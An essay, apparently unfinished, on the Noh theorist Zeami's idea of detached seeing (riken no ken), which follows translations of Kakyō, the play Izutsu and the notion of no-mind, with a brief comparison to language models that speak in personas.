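# Zeami's detached seeing: how a Noh actor watches himself while performing, and whether networks that play personas can be understood the same way

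## Who was Zeami, and what does a Noh actor do on stage?

Zeami Motokiyo (c. 1363 to 1443) was a Japanese actor, playwright and theorist of Noh, a theatre of masked dance, chant and role-playing. Noh took shape in his lifetime, and companies in Japan still perform it. He led a troupe, wrote dozens of plays and left a set of treatises on how an actor should train and perform. In one of them he asks the actor to be aware of his own performance as the audience sees it, which he called *riken no ken*, or detached seeing. He gave this advice to working actors whose living depended on being liked, and who performed in masks on a stage that spectators could see from more than one side.

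### From the riverbank to the court

Zeami's father Kan'ami (1333 to 1384) was a well-known performer of sarugaku, the entertainment from which Noh developed. *Blumenspiegel* (Elberfeld and Krings, 2023), a German edition of Zeami's treatise *Kakyō*, describes early sarugaku as close to a circus, with juggling and acrobatics alongside music, dance and mime. The players had no theatres. They performed at shrines or in the open by the river, and people called them "riverbank beggars".

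In 1374 Kan'ami and his son Zeami performed at a shrine in Kyoto for Ashikaga Yoshimitsu, the shogun, or military ruler of Japan. Accounts put Zeami's age at ten, eleven or twelve. Gerould, in *Theatre/Theory/Theatre*, writes that the seventeen-year-old shogun fell in love with the boy on first seeing him perform. The attachment scandalised the court, since actors came from the lowest class, but courtiers who wanted Yoshimitsu's favour gave the boy expensive presents. Nijō Yoshimoto, one of the most cultivated men of the time, taught him classical poetry and linked verse, according to *The Words of Zeami*, an online biography. Few actors had this kind of education, and Zeami's plays draw on it constantly.

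Zeami took over the troupe in his early twenties, when his father died. Patronage was unreliable. In his last years, Yoshimitsu came to prefer a rival, Inuō. Yoshimitsu's successor, Yoshimochi, favoured Zōami, who performed dengaku, a competing form of theatre, and the next shogun, Yoshinori, favoured Zeami's nephew On'ami. Zeami's son and chosen heir, Motomasa, died in 1432. Two years later, when Zeami was about seventy-two, the government banished him to the island of Sado. No official record of the exile survives to explain it. Elberfeld and Krings write that he returned to Kyoto after Yoshinori's death in 1441, but according to *The Words of Zeami*, he more likely died on Sado.

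An actor with this career had practical reasons to care how he looked from the seats. Troupes competed, sometimes in formal contests, and a defeated troupe could lose its patron. Audiences other than the shogun mattered too. Yusa (1987), in *Riken no Ken*, points out that Zeami and his father aimed to please country people in remote villages as well as the sophisticated public of the capital, and quotes Zeami's remark that "noh is an art that depends on the audience". She adds that he gave more thought to the connoisseurs over time.

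### The secret treatises

ARTCENA, the French centre for theatre and circus, counts twenty-one secret texts by Zeami, nineteen of them treatises on theatre. He wrote them for his successors, and the acting families kept them to themselves for centuries.

Two of them matter most for what follows. *Fūshikaden*, "Transmission of the Flower Through Forms", mostly records what Zeami learned from his father. It describes the actor's training from the age of seven to past fifty, and then the main types of role, including the woman, the old man, the mad person, the monk, the god and the demon. Elberfeld and Krings date its first three parts to about 1400 and the other four to the years up to 1418; Yusa dates the whole work to between 1400 and 1406. *Kakyō*, "The Mirror of the Flower", presents Zeami's own conclusions and applies detached seeing to the actor's training. Yusa dates it to 1420, but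 most accounts put its completion in 1424. *Kakyō (花鏡)*, an entry in a glossary of Noh, describes it as a compilation of what he had learned between the ages of forty and sixty, completed in stages and handed on to Motomasa. This gradual composition may partly explain the disagreement over its date.

The "flower" in both titles is Zeami's image for whatever makes a performance succeed with its audience. In the last part of *Fūshikaden*, which Gerould reprints in English, Zeami ties it to novelty. People love blossom because it comes in its season and then goes, and an actor holds his audience in the same way, by bringing out the right thing when they do not expect it. Readers who expect only Zen from Zeami will find his reason for secrecy practical. If spectators knew that the actor was trying to surprise them, they would wait for the surprise and it would fail. Zeami compares the actor to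 a general whose stratagem works only as long as the enemy has not heard of it, and adds that the actor must also hide the fact that he has a secret.

Zeami's treatises reached the public very late. A cache of them surfaced in 1908, and the scholar Yoshida Tōgo published sixteen in 1909. Fire destroyed major manuscripts after the Kantō earthquake of 1923, according to a Japan Times review of Tom Hare's translation, the first complete edition of the treatises in English. More writings kept turning up until 1955. So although the plays have been performed continuously, scholars have openly debated the theory for only a little more than a century. A Noh actor in 1750 may never have read about detached seeing.

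### The stage and the people on it

Noh companies today perform on a roofed platform with a pine tree painted on the back wall. The actors enter along a long bridge that joins the stage on the audience's left. The chorus sits on the right, and the musicians sit at the back. Yokohama Noh Theater's *Audience Seating (kensyo)* explains that the seats surround the stage from three directions, with one block facing it, another along the bridge, and a third fanning out between them from the front left pillar. Shoguns and feudal lords watched from the front. When the main actor stands near the bridge and turns to someone across the stage, the people in the side seats see his back.

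The actor can't see much on stage. Most main roles require a mask, and the Nohgaku Performers' Association describes the stage's four pillars as vital markers that masked performers use to work out where they are.

The main actor is the *shite*, or "doer". He may play a ghost, a god, a demon or a woman, and the performance is mostly his. The *waki*, or "man at the side", always plays a living man, often a priest, as Kyoto Travel's *nohgaku noh and kyogen theater* explains. The waki arrives somewhere and questions the shite's character, whose answers reveal the story. A chorus of about eight singers narrates and also takes over the shite's lines, in the first person, while he dances or stands still, so the character's voice can come from seated men several metres away from the actor's body. A flute and two or three drums accompany them. A stage assistant, usually an experienced shite actor,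 stands by in case a performer cannot go on.

According to Elberfeld and Krings, Noh has never had a director who stages a play and rehearses it with the company. Tradition fixes the words and most of the movements. The performers do not rehearse the piece together, so they adjust to one another during the performance, with some improvisation in the music. The nearest thing to a director is the shite, who according to Kyoto Travel decides the casting and acts as producer and scenographer. A European company normally has someone who watches rehearsals from the seats and tells the actors how a scene looks. The shite is on stage and cannot watch from there, and although he has had a teacher, nobody tells him on the day how the performance looks.

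A Noh actor performs a sequence of *kata*, fixed patterns of movement that tradition matches to particular phrases of the text. To show a woman looking out over a neglected grave, for example, he turns slowly at the line the choreography assigns, lowers the mask a little and moves its gaze in an arc across the bare boards. He follows this pattern rather than searching for a gesture the woman might plausibly make. Spectators who know the convention imagine grass growing there.

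All this describes Noh as companies perform it now. Stanford University dates the move indoors to 1882. The slow, gliding manner probably goes back only to the seventeenth century, and Elberfeld and Krings report that Zeami is supposed to have won his public with a dynamic, even acrobatic style. Nobody can reconstruct that style with certainty, but when Zeami tells an actor how to move, he may have in mind much quicker movement than audiences see today.

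### A woman looks into a well

Zeami's play *Izutsu* shows what a shite has to do. The title means the railing around the mouth of a well, and Tyler (1978) translates it as "The Well Cradle". In a record of his talks on Noh, Zeami places the play in the highest grade.

A travelling monk, the waki, stops on an autumn night at a ruined temple that once belonged to the ninth-century poet Ariwara no Narihira. A young woman comes to draw water and offers it at a grave mound. She claims to know little about Narihira, but as the monk questions her she tells the story in detail. Narihira and the daughter of Ki no Aritsune lived next door to each other as children. They used to look at their reflections in the well together and measure their height against its railing. They grew up, turned shy, exchanged poems and married. Later he began to visit another woman across the mountains, but he gave her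 up after hearing his wife recite a poem in which she worried about his safety on the night road. The young woman finally admits that she is that wife, and vanishes by the well.

The monk lies down to sleep. The shite returns in the same young woman's mask, but now wears the cloak and court headdress that Narihira left his wife as keepsakes. She dances very slowly, then goes to the well, which on stage is only a light frame with a spray of pampas grass tied to one corner. She parts the grass with her fan and looks in. She sees "Narihira's face" and says how much she misses him. She backs away slowly, hiding her tears. A temple bell rings, dawn comes, and the monk's dream ends.

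Only men performed Noh until the twentieth century, so for most of the play's history the moment at the well involved a man, masked as a woman, putting on a man's clothes and looking down at an imaginary reflection. In Quinn's translation (1995), in *Critical Perspectives on the Noh play Izutsu*, the moment closes with the line "though it is myself, how it fills me with longing". Quinn finds in the ghost "a dual and co-dependent awareness" that the face in the water both is and is not Narihira's. Tyler likewise insists that she does not take the face for flesh and blood. Hinoki Shoten's *Summary and Highlights of Noh Izutsu* instead describes the images of the two lovers coming together as one. In either reading the doubleness belongs to the character, and the play cannot settle whether the actor is also in two states at once.

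The reviews of this scene that Quinn collects show what critics expect of the actor. In 1916 Sakamoto Setchō complained that one actor's gaze over the grass had no effect, but found that the eyes of the mask came alive at the well. He attributed this to a longing that filled the actor's whole being, which he distinguished from raw emotion. In 1954 Ōkōchi Toshiteru objected to a shite who rushed at the well so violently that he seemed about to crash into it, which was realism without poetry. He also criticized the head of an acting school who was so afraid of mistakes that he executed the forms and nothing else. In 1991 Dōmoto Masaki faulted a leading actor for gripping the pampas grass so high that his fingertips stuck out of his sleeve, because bare fingertips were too raw for so abstract a scene. These modern critics cannot speak for Zeami's public, but they make competing demands on the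 actor. He has to fill the form with feeling while controlling how it looks, down to his fingers, and he has to do this in a mask, with no mirror and no director.

### Networks that speak in character

People have begun to ask whether a language model is immersed in the characters it plays or keeps some distance from them, as they used to ask about actors. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function that produces text one piece at a time. Its developers adjust the numbers inside the function until it predicts well how passages of human writing continue. Much of that writing consists of somebody speaking in a particular voice, so the finished network can continue a text as a ship's captain or a grieving widow. A persona is a character of this kind that a user tells the network to speak as or that developers train into it. To make a chatbot, developers train the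 network further until it responds by default as one helpful and fairly even-tempered character, which researchers call the Assistant. The network resembles an actor in that it can produce many characters, and what a character says about itself, such as that it is sixty years old or has spent its life at sea, is not true of the network.

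## What did Zeami say about seeing oneself from outside?

Zeami's account of seeing oneself from outside is advice about dancing, and it takes up sixteen short sentences of *Kakyō*. The treatise opens with six articles on technique, followed by twelve notes on matters such as timing, training and criticism. The passage ends the sixth article, in which Zeami argues that dance is rooted in the voice.

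Before he introduces detached seeing, Zeami describes several effects from the audience's point of view. An actor who has to weep should let the audience hear the word "weep" just before he raises his sleeve to his face. If he raises it too early, the moment ends on the word instead of the gesture. An actor who stamps hard should keep his body quiet, so that the stamp is loud but he does not look rough. Both rules serve the audience, but an actor can learn them from a teacher and follow them without knowing how he looks. Zeami uses detached seeing for a part of dancing that no such rule covers.

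### A bird on the wind

In *Kakyō* (Hosei University's Japanese text, *花鏡*), Zeami lists five kinds of skill in dance. The first is gesture, in which the dancer learns to join his hands, to extend and withdraw them, and to take a whole dance through its introduction, development and finale. A pupil can learn all of this by copying a teacher.

Zeami calls the second kind simply skill in dance, though he admits that gesture is dance too. This skill lies in the bearing of the whole figure, while the hands and feet do nothing in particular. Zeami compares the effect to a bird in flight that follows the wind. In a note to his 1969 Spanish translation of Zeami's *Kakyo*, Kazuya Sakai explains that this skill covers everything in dance apart from movement, meaning the general attitude of the body.

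A third skill coordinates gesture and bearing. Zeami calls gesture "patterned" and bearing "unpatterned", as one might describe cloth, and he thinks a dance becomes interesting to watch when the dancer brings the two into harmony. In the last two skills, one leads and the other supports it. He thinks leading with gesture suits male roles, and he recommends leading with bearing for women.

Zeami introduces the rule of eyes in front, mind behind (*mokuzen shingo*) only at this point. He immediately says that it is a precaution for the skill in dance, the one with the bird, as Sakai translates the sentence. Yusa, who worked from a different edition, has Zeami link the rule to his advice on all five kinds of dance, which makes it harder to see why he needed it. A dancer can watch his own hand go out and compare it with his teacher's, but he cannot watch his own bearing, because bearing is how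 his whole figure looks at once, and he cannot see that from the inside.

### The passage, sentence by sentence

Zeami tells the actor to look ahead with his eyes and place his mind behind him. *Noh, Kyari and Mario playing Call of Duty* (2013), a blog post, reproduces the English translation by J. Thomas Rimer and Yamazaki Masakazu, in which "the eyes look ahead and the spirit looks behind". Readers of this translation may well picture a second pair of eyes in the back of the actor's head. In the Japanese, however, only the eyes look, and Zeami does not yet say what the mind will do behind the actor.

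Zeami calls the figure that people see from the seats "my *riken*", my detached perception. Although the spectators do the seeing, he counts what they see as the actor's own. What the actor sees with his own eyes is *gaken*, self-centred seeing, which Zeami says is not detached seeing. His word for the audience, *kensho*, combines the characters for "see" and "place", and Noh theatres still use it for the seats.

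Yusa traces Zeami's term *gaken* to the Diamond Sutra, a Buddhist scripture, where it means the view that centres on the self. She describes it as a way of seeing coloured by preconceptions and feelings. Zeami may have wanted that overtone, but his complaint in this passage is about the limits of eyesight. An actor's eyes are in one place and point one way, so even an actor with no vanity can see only part of himself.

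In the next sentence, which is the central one, Zeami writes that what the actor sees by detached seeing is what he sees when he is of one mind with the audience, and that at that moment he gets a view of his own figure. Translators disagree about this sentence more than any other in the passage.

Zeami then turns to the actor's back. An actor who has his own figure in view sees left and right, front and back. With his eyes alone, he can see the front and the two sides but not how he looks from behind, so he cannot tell where his figure is *zoku*, or vulgar. In a later note of *Kakyō*, Zeami applies this word to any role that an actor plays with a poor bearing. He asks the reader to imagine people of every rank, from great ladies down to beggars, each wearing a spray of blossom. Anyone looking at them would call all the flowers beautiful. The flower stands for a beauty of bearing that the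 actor must keep in every part, so an ungainly back would count heavily against him even if he had imitated the character perfectly.

Zeami's remedy is for the actor to share the audience's view, come to know even the parts of his body he cannot see, and form a graceful figure with all his limbs in harmony. Zeami suggests that this is what his rule of placing the mind behind means.

He also tells the actor to remember that the eye does not see itself. Sakai takes this common saying to mean that a person's eye gives him a distorted idea of himself. Yusa translates it literally, which fits better, because Zeami has been discussing what the actor cannot see and has said nothing about distortion. Zeami has already mentioned the actor's back, and the saying implies that a glance over the shoulder would not be enough, because the actor still could not see his own eyes or the mask that covers them.

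Zeami promises that an actor who masters seeing himself from outside will have a dance like a flower or a jewel. His terms for a graceful figure and a graceful dance share a written character with *yūgen*, the refined beauty he ranks above everything else in his art. He doesn't mention insight or peace of mind as a reward.

The last sentence of the passage mentions a *tanbankan*, and nobody is certain how to read it. The word is Chinese slang, popular with Zen writers, for a man carrying a plank, who sees only what is in front of him. Sakai, following other specialists, treats it as the title of a secret treatise that Zeami is quoting, and mentions the man with the plank in a note. Yusa thinks Zeami is addressing the man himself and telling him to mind his right and left, front and back. The practical advice is the same in both readings.

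### One mind, or the audience's eyes?

In Japanese, the central sentence is *riken no ken nite miru tokoro wa sunawachi kenjo dōshin no ken nari*. The difficult phrase is *kenjo dōshin*, "audience, same mind" (*kenjo* is another reading of *kensho*). Yusa takes it to mean that the actor who uses detached seeing is "of one mind with the audience", while Sakai takes it to mean that he becomes the audience and sees with its eyes. In *Zeami's Riken and Gadamer's Spiel*, Nishiuchi (1995) writes that the actor "hermeneutically corresponds with the spectator", meaning that the two arrive at the character together, through interpretation.

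If Sakai is right about the eyes, the actor needs something like a picture of himself from the seats, and he needs several because spectators sit on more than one side of him. Zeami's wording gives Sakai some support. When Zeami repeats the thought a few lines later, he replaces "same mind" with *dōken*, "same seeing".

"Mind" suggests that the actor also shares the way the audience experiences the performance. In *Shikadō*, a shorter treatise from the same period, Zeami writes that people who understand Noh see it with their minds, and those who don't understand it see it with their eyes. It would be strange for him to want the actor to borrow the eyes of people who don't understand Noh. The next article in *Kakyō* also suggests this reading. In it, the shite walks out along the bridge, stops, takes in the audience, and starts to sing at the instant everyone expects him to. If he is a little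 late, their attention slackens and his voice no longer moves them. He could see his own back perfectly and still miss that moment, because it depends on what the audience expects.

So Yusa's wording keeps more of what Zeami asks for. Sight still plays a part, since people can see a clumsy back. Philosophers still disagree about whether the actor reaches this shared view by imagining it or in some other way, and Zeami's grammar doesn't settle the question.

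Nishiuchi's version differs more fundamentally because it changes what *riken* is. In his translation of the opening definition, *riken* is something the spectator "both educes from the body of the actor and projects onto it". Zeami wrote only that the figure seen from the seats is my *riken*. The additions come from Nishiuchi's comparison with Hans-Georg Gadamer, a German philosopher who thought that a play absorbs both its players and its spectators. In this reading, *riken* arises between the actor's body and the spectator's mind, and lasts only while the spectator is interpreting what he sees.

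This reading has some merit. A masked man is the woman of *Izutsu* only because the audience is willing to take him for her, and the idea of a shared appearance would explain why Zeami calls the audience's view "mine". But Nishiuchi quotes five sentences of the passage and stops just before Zeami discusses the actor's back. The rest of the passage is about finding and correcting faults, and a fault such as hunched shoulders is there whether or not the audience helps create the character.

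### A good front and a bad back

Suppose an actor is dancing the woman in *Izutsu*, a role in which, by Zeami's rule, gesture should follow bearing. He has stopped near the bridge and turned towards the waki across the stage. His fan is at the right height, his sleeve hangs well, and from the front seats he looks like a young woman lost in thought. But the people sitting along the bridge see his back, and to them he looks like a tired man of fifty, because his shoulders have crept up and pulled the robe tight between them.

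With self-centred seeing, the actor sees what is in front of him: a pillar, some floor and the tip of his fan. The fan is where the choreography puts it, so he has no reason to change anything. He can't see the space behind him, and nothing in his view suggests that he is missing it, so he can sincerely think that the dance is going well.

The actor's *riken*, as *Kakyō* uses the word, is how he looks from the seats. At this moment he looks good from the front and bad from beside the bridge, whether or not he knows it.

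With detached seeing, he keeps his eyes on the pillar while thinking about how the woman looks from behind. He notices his shoulders as the people by the bridge do, and lets them drop without turning round or changing the choreography. The fault was in his bearing rather than his gestures, so correcting the fan would not have helped. Once his back matches his arm, he has the figure Zeami describes, with all its parts in accord.

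The actor needs to follow both halves of the rule. If he concentrated so much on how his back looked that he stopped watching where he was going, he could walk into a stage pillar.

### The same words in five other treatises

Yusa found *riken no ken* (detached seeing), or *riken* alone, in six of Zeami's treatises. (She speaks of six appearances, but the *Kakyō* passage contains five by itself.) *Kakyō* uses the term differently from the others. By her reading, the seeing belongs to the audience in four of the other five treatises, and to nobody in particular in the last.

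In *Shikadō*, which he dated to 1420, Zeami describes the skin, flesh and bones of an actor's art. Bone is inborn ability, flesh is the power that comes from training in song and dance, and skin is the ease and beauty of the finished appearance. He complains that the actors of his day manage only a little skin, and not even real skin. An actor must have all three and also unite them. In Hosei University's *至花道*, the Japanese text of this treatise, he explains how to tell when an actor has done this. During the performance, the audience is lost in enjoyment and wonder. When they think back calmly afterwards, they find no weakness anywhere, which is the effect of bone, no end to what he could do, which is the effect of flesh, and grace wherever they look, which is the effect of skin. All this appears to their *riken no ken*, which Yusa calls the audience's faculty of aesthetic judgement. The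 spectators are judging somebody else, at some distance in time from the performance.

*Goi*, from about 1425, sorts performances into five kinds, with the ineffable kind first and the kind that moves an audience second. An actor moves people by surprising their minds and eyes. Zeami writes that a sudden shift in the focus of attention can move *riken no ken*. Here the actor stirs this faculty in the spectators during the performance, whereas in *Shikadō* they used it to judge afterwards.

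In *Yūgaku shudō fūken*, from about 1424, Zeami uses the Heart Sutra's line "form is emptiness, emptiness is form" to distinguish art that achieves full expression from a higher art that has gone beyond expression. His example of the higher art is a poem by Fujiwara no Teika, in which a traveller crosses the plain of Sano in the snow at dusk and finds nowhere to rest his horse and brush off his sleeves. The poem has no unusual words or visible devices. A master's acting is similar, and it arouses what Zeami calls a feeling of no-feeling. Yusa takes *riken no ken* to be the discerning mind in the audience that responds to such acting.

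*Kyūi*, from about 1428, ranks the actor's art in nine grades. Zeami describes the highest with a Zen saying, "In Silla, the sun is bright in the middle of the night" (Silla was a Korean kingdom). He says such art is beyond praise and reaches the audience's *riken*. In *Kakyō* this short form of the word meant the actor's appearance, but here, if Yusa is right, it means the spectators' power to perceive him.

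The remaining text is *Rikugi* (1428), in which Zeami matches his grades to the six categories of classical poetry. The name of the second-highest grade combines the words for beautiful appearance, depth and flower, and Zeami explains each in turn. In Hosei University's text, the entry for "deep" consists only of the words *riken no ken*. Yusa connects it with a story about Mount Fuji in *Kyūi*. Someone said that the snow on Fuji never melts because the mountain is high, and a Chinese critic corrected him, saying that it never melts because the mountain is deep. Zeami comments that height has a limit and depth has none. Yusa concludes that *riken no ken* in *Rikugi* is the aesthetic mind in general, which actor and audience share, but that is a lot to infer from a one-phrase definition.

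It is not certain whether Zeami first used the term "detached seeing" for the audience's seeing or the actor's. Yusa says that *Shikadō* introduced the term, which would make the audience's seeing the original meaning and the actor's an application of it. But Sakai reports that by about 1418 Zeami had written an earlier book, *Kashū*, which contained most of the chapters of *Kakyō*. If the passage on dance was among them, he told actors to use detached seeing before he credited spectators with it.

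### Omote and Kanze Hisao

Scholars have interpreted these varied uses differently. Yusa reports that Omote Akira, who edited the treatises, distinguished at least two meanings. The first is what the audience sees of the actor. The second is a quality that the audience feels, by which art expresses something beyond itself. *Kakyō* fits the first meaning well, since the dancer there is trying to grasp what the audience sees of him. The second suits the snow at Sano and the midnight sun. Omote did not try to reduce either meaning to the other.

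In 1976 the Noh actor Kanze Hisao objected to the general opinion that the passages contradict one another. Reading them as a stage performer, he found "a fundamentally consistent content". He thought Zeami was approaching the hardest problem of theatre from several angles, which is that actor and audience have to exist together in one event. Yusa agrees and builds on his reading. She argues that all six uses concern a single reality of the mind, which she explains through Zen enlightenment and no-mind, the state in which an actor performs without deliberate thought.

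Kanze's testimony deserves weight because Zeami wrote for actors, and few of his modern commentators have been actors. But Kanze shows only that the passages address one problem, and an author can use a word in several senses while addressing one problem. Yusa's stronger claim depends partly on the explanations of the term that she adds in brackets as she translates. These change from "aesthetic perception" in one treatise to "the mind of the audience" in another and "the aesthetic mind" in a third. The unity she finds may be real, but the most general of the three meanings, which connects the other two, rests on the single phrase in *Rikugi*.

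It is easier to defend a weaker consistency between these passages, which is that most of them describe someone perceiving a performance from a position other than the performer's own. Spectators are already in that position, and in *Shikadō* they also have the advantage of looking back after the performance. Only the actor in *Kakyō* has to make an effort to reach it. This reading would explain how Zeami could use one phrase for both actor and spectators and still think he was discussing the same thing, and it requires no theory of enlightenment. It explains less about *Rikugi*, where there may not be enough text to interpret.

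In present-day Noh, the actor's sense has become standard. The glossary entry *Riken (離見)* defines the word as the actor leaving his own viewpoint to observe his performance, and the entire stage, from a distance. The entry adds that this matters all the more because Noh has no director. A companion entry, *Riken-no-ken (離見の見)*, describes the ability to judge one's own technique objectively and reports that performers take the idea to heart. Both entries are somewhat broader than *Kakyō*, where Zeami discusses one dancer's figure and does not mention the rest of the stage.

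From here on, "detached seeing" means the actor's awareness, as in *Kakyō*, and *riken* by itself means the appearance that the audience sees. Zeami contrasts the term with self-centred seeing only in *Kakyō*, which is also the only treatise where he turns it into an instruction that a performer can try to follow. The other treatises may be more informative about what he valued in a spectator.

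## How can an actor watch himself and still be wholly in the role?

Zeami also wanted an actor to become the person he was playing so completely that he stopped trying to imitate anyone. He thought the best acting happens at the rank of no-mind (*mushin*), without deliberate thought. Both seem to conflict with detached seeing, which requires the actor to keep track of details like the position of his own shoulders.

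### The old man at the temple festival

Zeami calls an actor's imitation of a type of person or being *monomane*, or role-playing. In the last part of *Fūshikaden*, which he signed in 1418, he describes a rank of no imitation. In the translation that Gerould reprints, an actor reaches this rank when he has mastered every technique of role-playing and has truly become his subject. He then has no reason to want to imitate it.

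Zeami gives the example of an old man who dresses up to dance and make music at a procession or temple entertainment. A gifted actor comes to have that man's mind. An old man has no wish to imitate an old man, so the actor thinks only about the part that he, as the old man, will play in the entertainment.

Zeami's instructions for playing an old man are practical. He thinks old people want above all to look young, but their limbs are heavy and they are hard of hearing. So the actor should dance in the youthful way the old man would like to dance, and let his feet and hands respond an instant after the drum, rather than simply copy the outward signs of age. The audience sees a man trying to be young and not quite managing it. Zeami compares the effect to a flower on an ancient tree.

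An actor could learn to come in late just by counting, and Zeami recommends the delay partly because spectators will find it novel. He evidently saw no conflict between trying to affect the audience in this way and having an old man's mind. His example is also easier than most, because this old man is about to perform and cares how he looks, so an actor who becomes him takes on that concern too.

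In *Kakyō*, becoming the character starts with posture. One of the opening articles, in Hosei University's Japanese text, tells the actor to become the thing first and imitate its actions afterwards. To become an old man, he bends at the hips, walks as if his legs were weak, and reaches out and draws back his hands in short movements. For a woman he keeps his hips straighter, holds his hands high and lets his whole body go soft, with no force in his mind. For an angry role he puts force into his mind and braces his body. Once he has the shape, he dances, sings and moves from inside it. Zeami doesn't ask him to recall a grief of his own or to work out the character's past. (The bent hips fit awkwardly with the earlier advice about the signs of age, unless Zeami means them as the body in which the old man tries to look young.)

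Nagatomo (1981), in *Zeami's conception of freedom*, explains the rank of no imitation as a result of training the body. A beginner copies his teacher and keeps his own inclinations out of it. Zeami calls this a style without mastery. After years of this, the actor comes to own what he imitates and no longer intends to imitate. Nagatomo describes the untrained body as heavy, something the mind has to direct. It grows lighter with practice until the actor can move without thinking. This is necessary because nobody could produce the flow of a Noh dance while working out how to coordinate his limbs.

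On this account the actor loses an intention, which doesn't obviously rule out every kind of self-awareness. A fluent speaker of a foreign language no longer tries to get the verbs right, but she notices when she gets one wrong. In *Outline of Zeami's Philosophy of Practice and Expertise*, Nishihira (2009) makes the stronger claim that the actor has to surrender his skills, his intentions and his self-awareness to identify with the role. If that is right, the actor would also have to give up detached seeing, at least in the form a learner practises.

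### Ten parts mind, seven parts body

In the second article of *Kakyō*, Zeami tells the actor to move his mind ten tenths and his body seven tenths. A pupil begins by moving his hands and feet exactly as his teacher directs. Once he has thoroughly mastered this, he starts to hold back a little, so that his hand moves less than his mind. Zeami extends the rule beyond dancing to every way of standing and moving on stage.

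*Opening the Actor's Spiritual Heart* (Wylie-Marques, 2003) pairs this rule with a remark by Kanze Tetsunojō, a twentieth-century actor in Zeami's lineage. Kanze describes all his energies moving in one direction while somewhere inside he restrains the movement with all his strength, yet he still goes where the character's fate leads him. "Going and keeping myself from going becomes the focal point of the drama," he says. His account can't establish what Zeami felt, but it does show how an actor might follow a movement and restrain it at the same time.

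A later note in *Kakyō* warns beginners not to copy a master's ease, however attractive it looks. The master trained mind and body to the full before he began to hold his body back. A young actor who copies the result has both mind and body at seven tenths, and he stops improving. So, Zeami says, a good teacher doesn't teach the way he now performs. He goes back to how he worked as a beginner and makes the pupil do everything fully.

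### Doing nothing

Some spectators told Zeami that the moments when the actor does nothing are the interesting ones. These moments fall between dance, song, gesture and role-playing, which are all things an actor does with his body. Zeami gave the remark a whole note in *Kakyō* because it is odd to praise an actor for what he has apparently left out.

Zeami explains that the actor stays inwardly attentive through every gap, when the dance stops or the singing ends, and that this attention reaches the audience rather as a scent does. Wylie-Marques gives an example from *Shunkan*, a play that tradition attributes to Zeami. The priest Shunkan, in exile on an island, holds a letter that pardons his two companions and does not mention him. While the chorus sings, he sits still in the middle of the stage for a long time, with his mask tilted slightly forward. The actor has almost nothing to work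 with except his attention. If his mind wandered, his posture might not change, but by Zeami's account the scene would lose what makes it worth watching.

The audience should feel the effect of this attention but must not notice the actor paying it. If they can see him concentrating, his concentration becomes another action, and he is no longer doing nothing. To avoid this, Zeami has the actor link what comes before and after the gap at the rank of no-mind, hiding his own mind even from himself.

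Translators have found this sentence hard. Rimer and Yamazaki, whose version Gerould reprints, write of "a concentration that transcends his own consciousness". Tsunoda and Keene, in *Seami on the Art of the Nō*, describe the actor entering a state of "mindlessness" in which he conceals his intent even from himself. "Mindlessness" is an unfortunate word because in English it suggests that the actor isn't paying attention. Zeami writes that the actor hides his mind, which implies that he still has one. In a Japanese essay on no-mind, Nishihira quotes Yamazaki's modern Japanese version, in which the actor is so absorbed in the performance that he is unaware of his own care.

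Nishihira also explains why the actor has to hide this care from himself as well as from the audience. If he decides to concentrate as the dance stops, he has given himself a task for the pause, and the pause is no longer empty. Nishihira adds that Zeami cannot mean tension, if tension involves stiffening. The actor stays quietly attentive throughout the play, during the gestures as well as between them, and the audience notices his attention in the pauses because nothing hides it there.

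### The puppet's strings

Zeami illustrates this with a Zen verse in which beings are born and die, go and come, like puppets on a stage that tumble down in pieces when a string breaks. Tsunoda and Keene attribute the verse to an unknown Zen master. *Sketches of Three Puppets* (Kindai University, 2024) identifies him as Gettan Sōkō (1326 to 1389) and explains that the puppet, which seems to move by itself but is moved by its string, stands for deluded life in the cycle of birth and death.

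Zeami explains the verse in much the same way and then applies it to acting. The roles an actor plays are artificial, like the puppets, and his mind holds them up as the strings do. If the audience saw his mind at work, they would be seeing the strings. He should use his mind to tie all his skills together without anyone noticing, and then his Noh will have life. The string breaks in the verse, but Zeami wants the actor to keep it whole day and night, whether walking, sitting or lying down. He calls the note one of his most secret teachings.

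In this image, Zeami identifies the mind with the strings that hold the puppet together. Strings can't see, and he doesn't mention a puppeteer, who could see the puppet from outside. The image therefore doesn't support an account of detached seeing in which the actor is both puppet and puppeteer.

Nishihira points out another difficulty in the note. Zeami tells the actor to link the gaps at the rank of no-mind, then says in the next sentence that the actor links all his skills by "one mind". Critics have concluded that Zeami had not yet reached real no-mind, since some mind is still at work. Nishihira answers that the two are the same experience for a man on stage, and that the objection doesn't reflect what performing is like. He concedes that Zeami seems to do away with the one mind too in other passages, and wonders whether Zeami had by then begun to think beyond the stage. But for the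 working actor of *Kakyō*, no-mind includes an attention that never lapses.

### No-mind and an empty head

An inattentive actor may also perform without deliberate thought, and Zeami carefully distinguished him from the master. Nishihira takes the clearest example from Zeami's remarks on singing that has no brilliant passages and draws no attention to its melody. One singer reaches this plainness after long experience, having first achieved brilliance and then moved beyond it. A singer who knows nothing about melody and has never learned accentuation may also sing plainly, but his plainness is "simply vacancy of mind". Zeami ranks the experienced singer's plainness above brilliance because it still contains the brilliance.

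Wylie-Marques explains no-mind through Zen training. She reports Otomo Taishi's finding that Zeami became a lay monk at twenty-one, and she compares the actor who sits motionless in *Shunkan* to a monk in seated meditation. The monk holds a fixed posture, which he corrects deliberately at first and gradually stops needing to correct. This is a plausible model for how an actor might come to perform without supervising himself, but she says that her interpretation of Zeami's writings on training is intuitive and rests mainly on her experience of her own body. Nishihira had heard for years that Zeami danced in a state of Zen enlightenment, but he grew uneasy with this idea. The more he read the treatises, the more he found conscious devices, precautions and manoeuvres for handling an audience. Where Zeami does discuss no-mind, Nishihira finds that he writes mostly about how difficult it is to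 reach.

Spectators can experience no-mind too. In *Kakyō*, Zeami describes a response beyond finding a performance interesting, when a spectator gasps before he knows that he is enjoying himself. Zeami notes that in the *Book of Changes*, a Chinese classic, the character for "feeling" lacks the part that means "mind", and he thinks this is because real feeling leaves no room for a mind. Yusa distinguishes two senses of "no-mind" in Zeami's writings. The first is the state before any reflection, in which a person simply responds, and the second is an enlightened mind that is aware of that state. The puzzle about detached seeing is hardest for the first sense, because a person who is simply responding isn't observing himself. The second includes some awareness, but Yusa needs a theory of Zen enlightenment to describe it.

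### An actor who is not possessed

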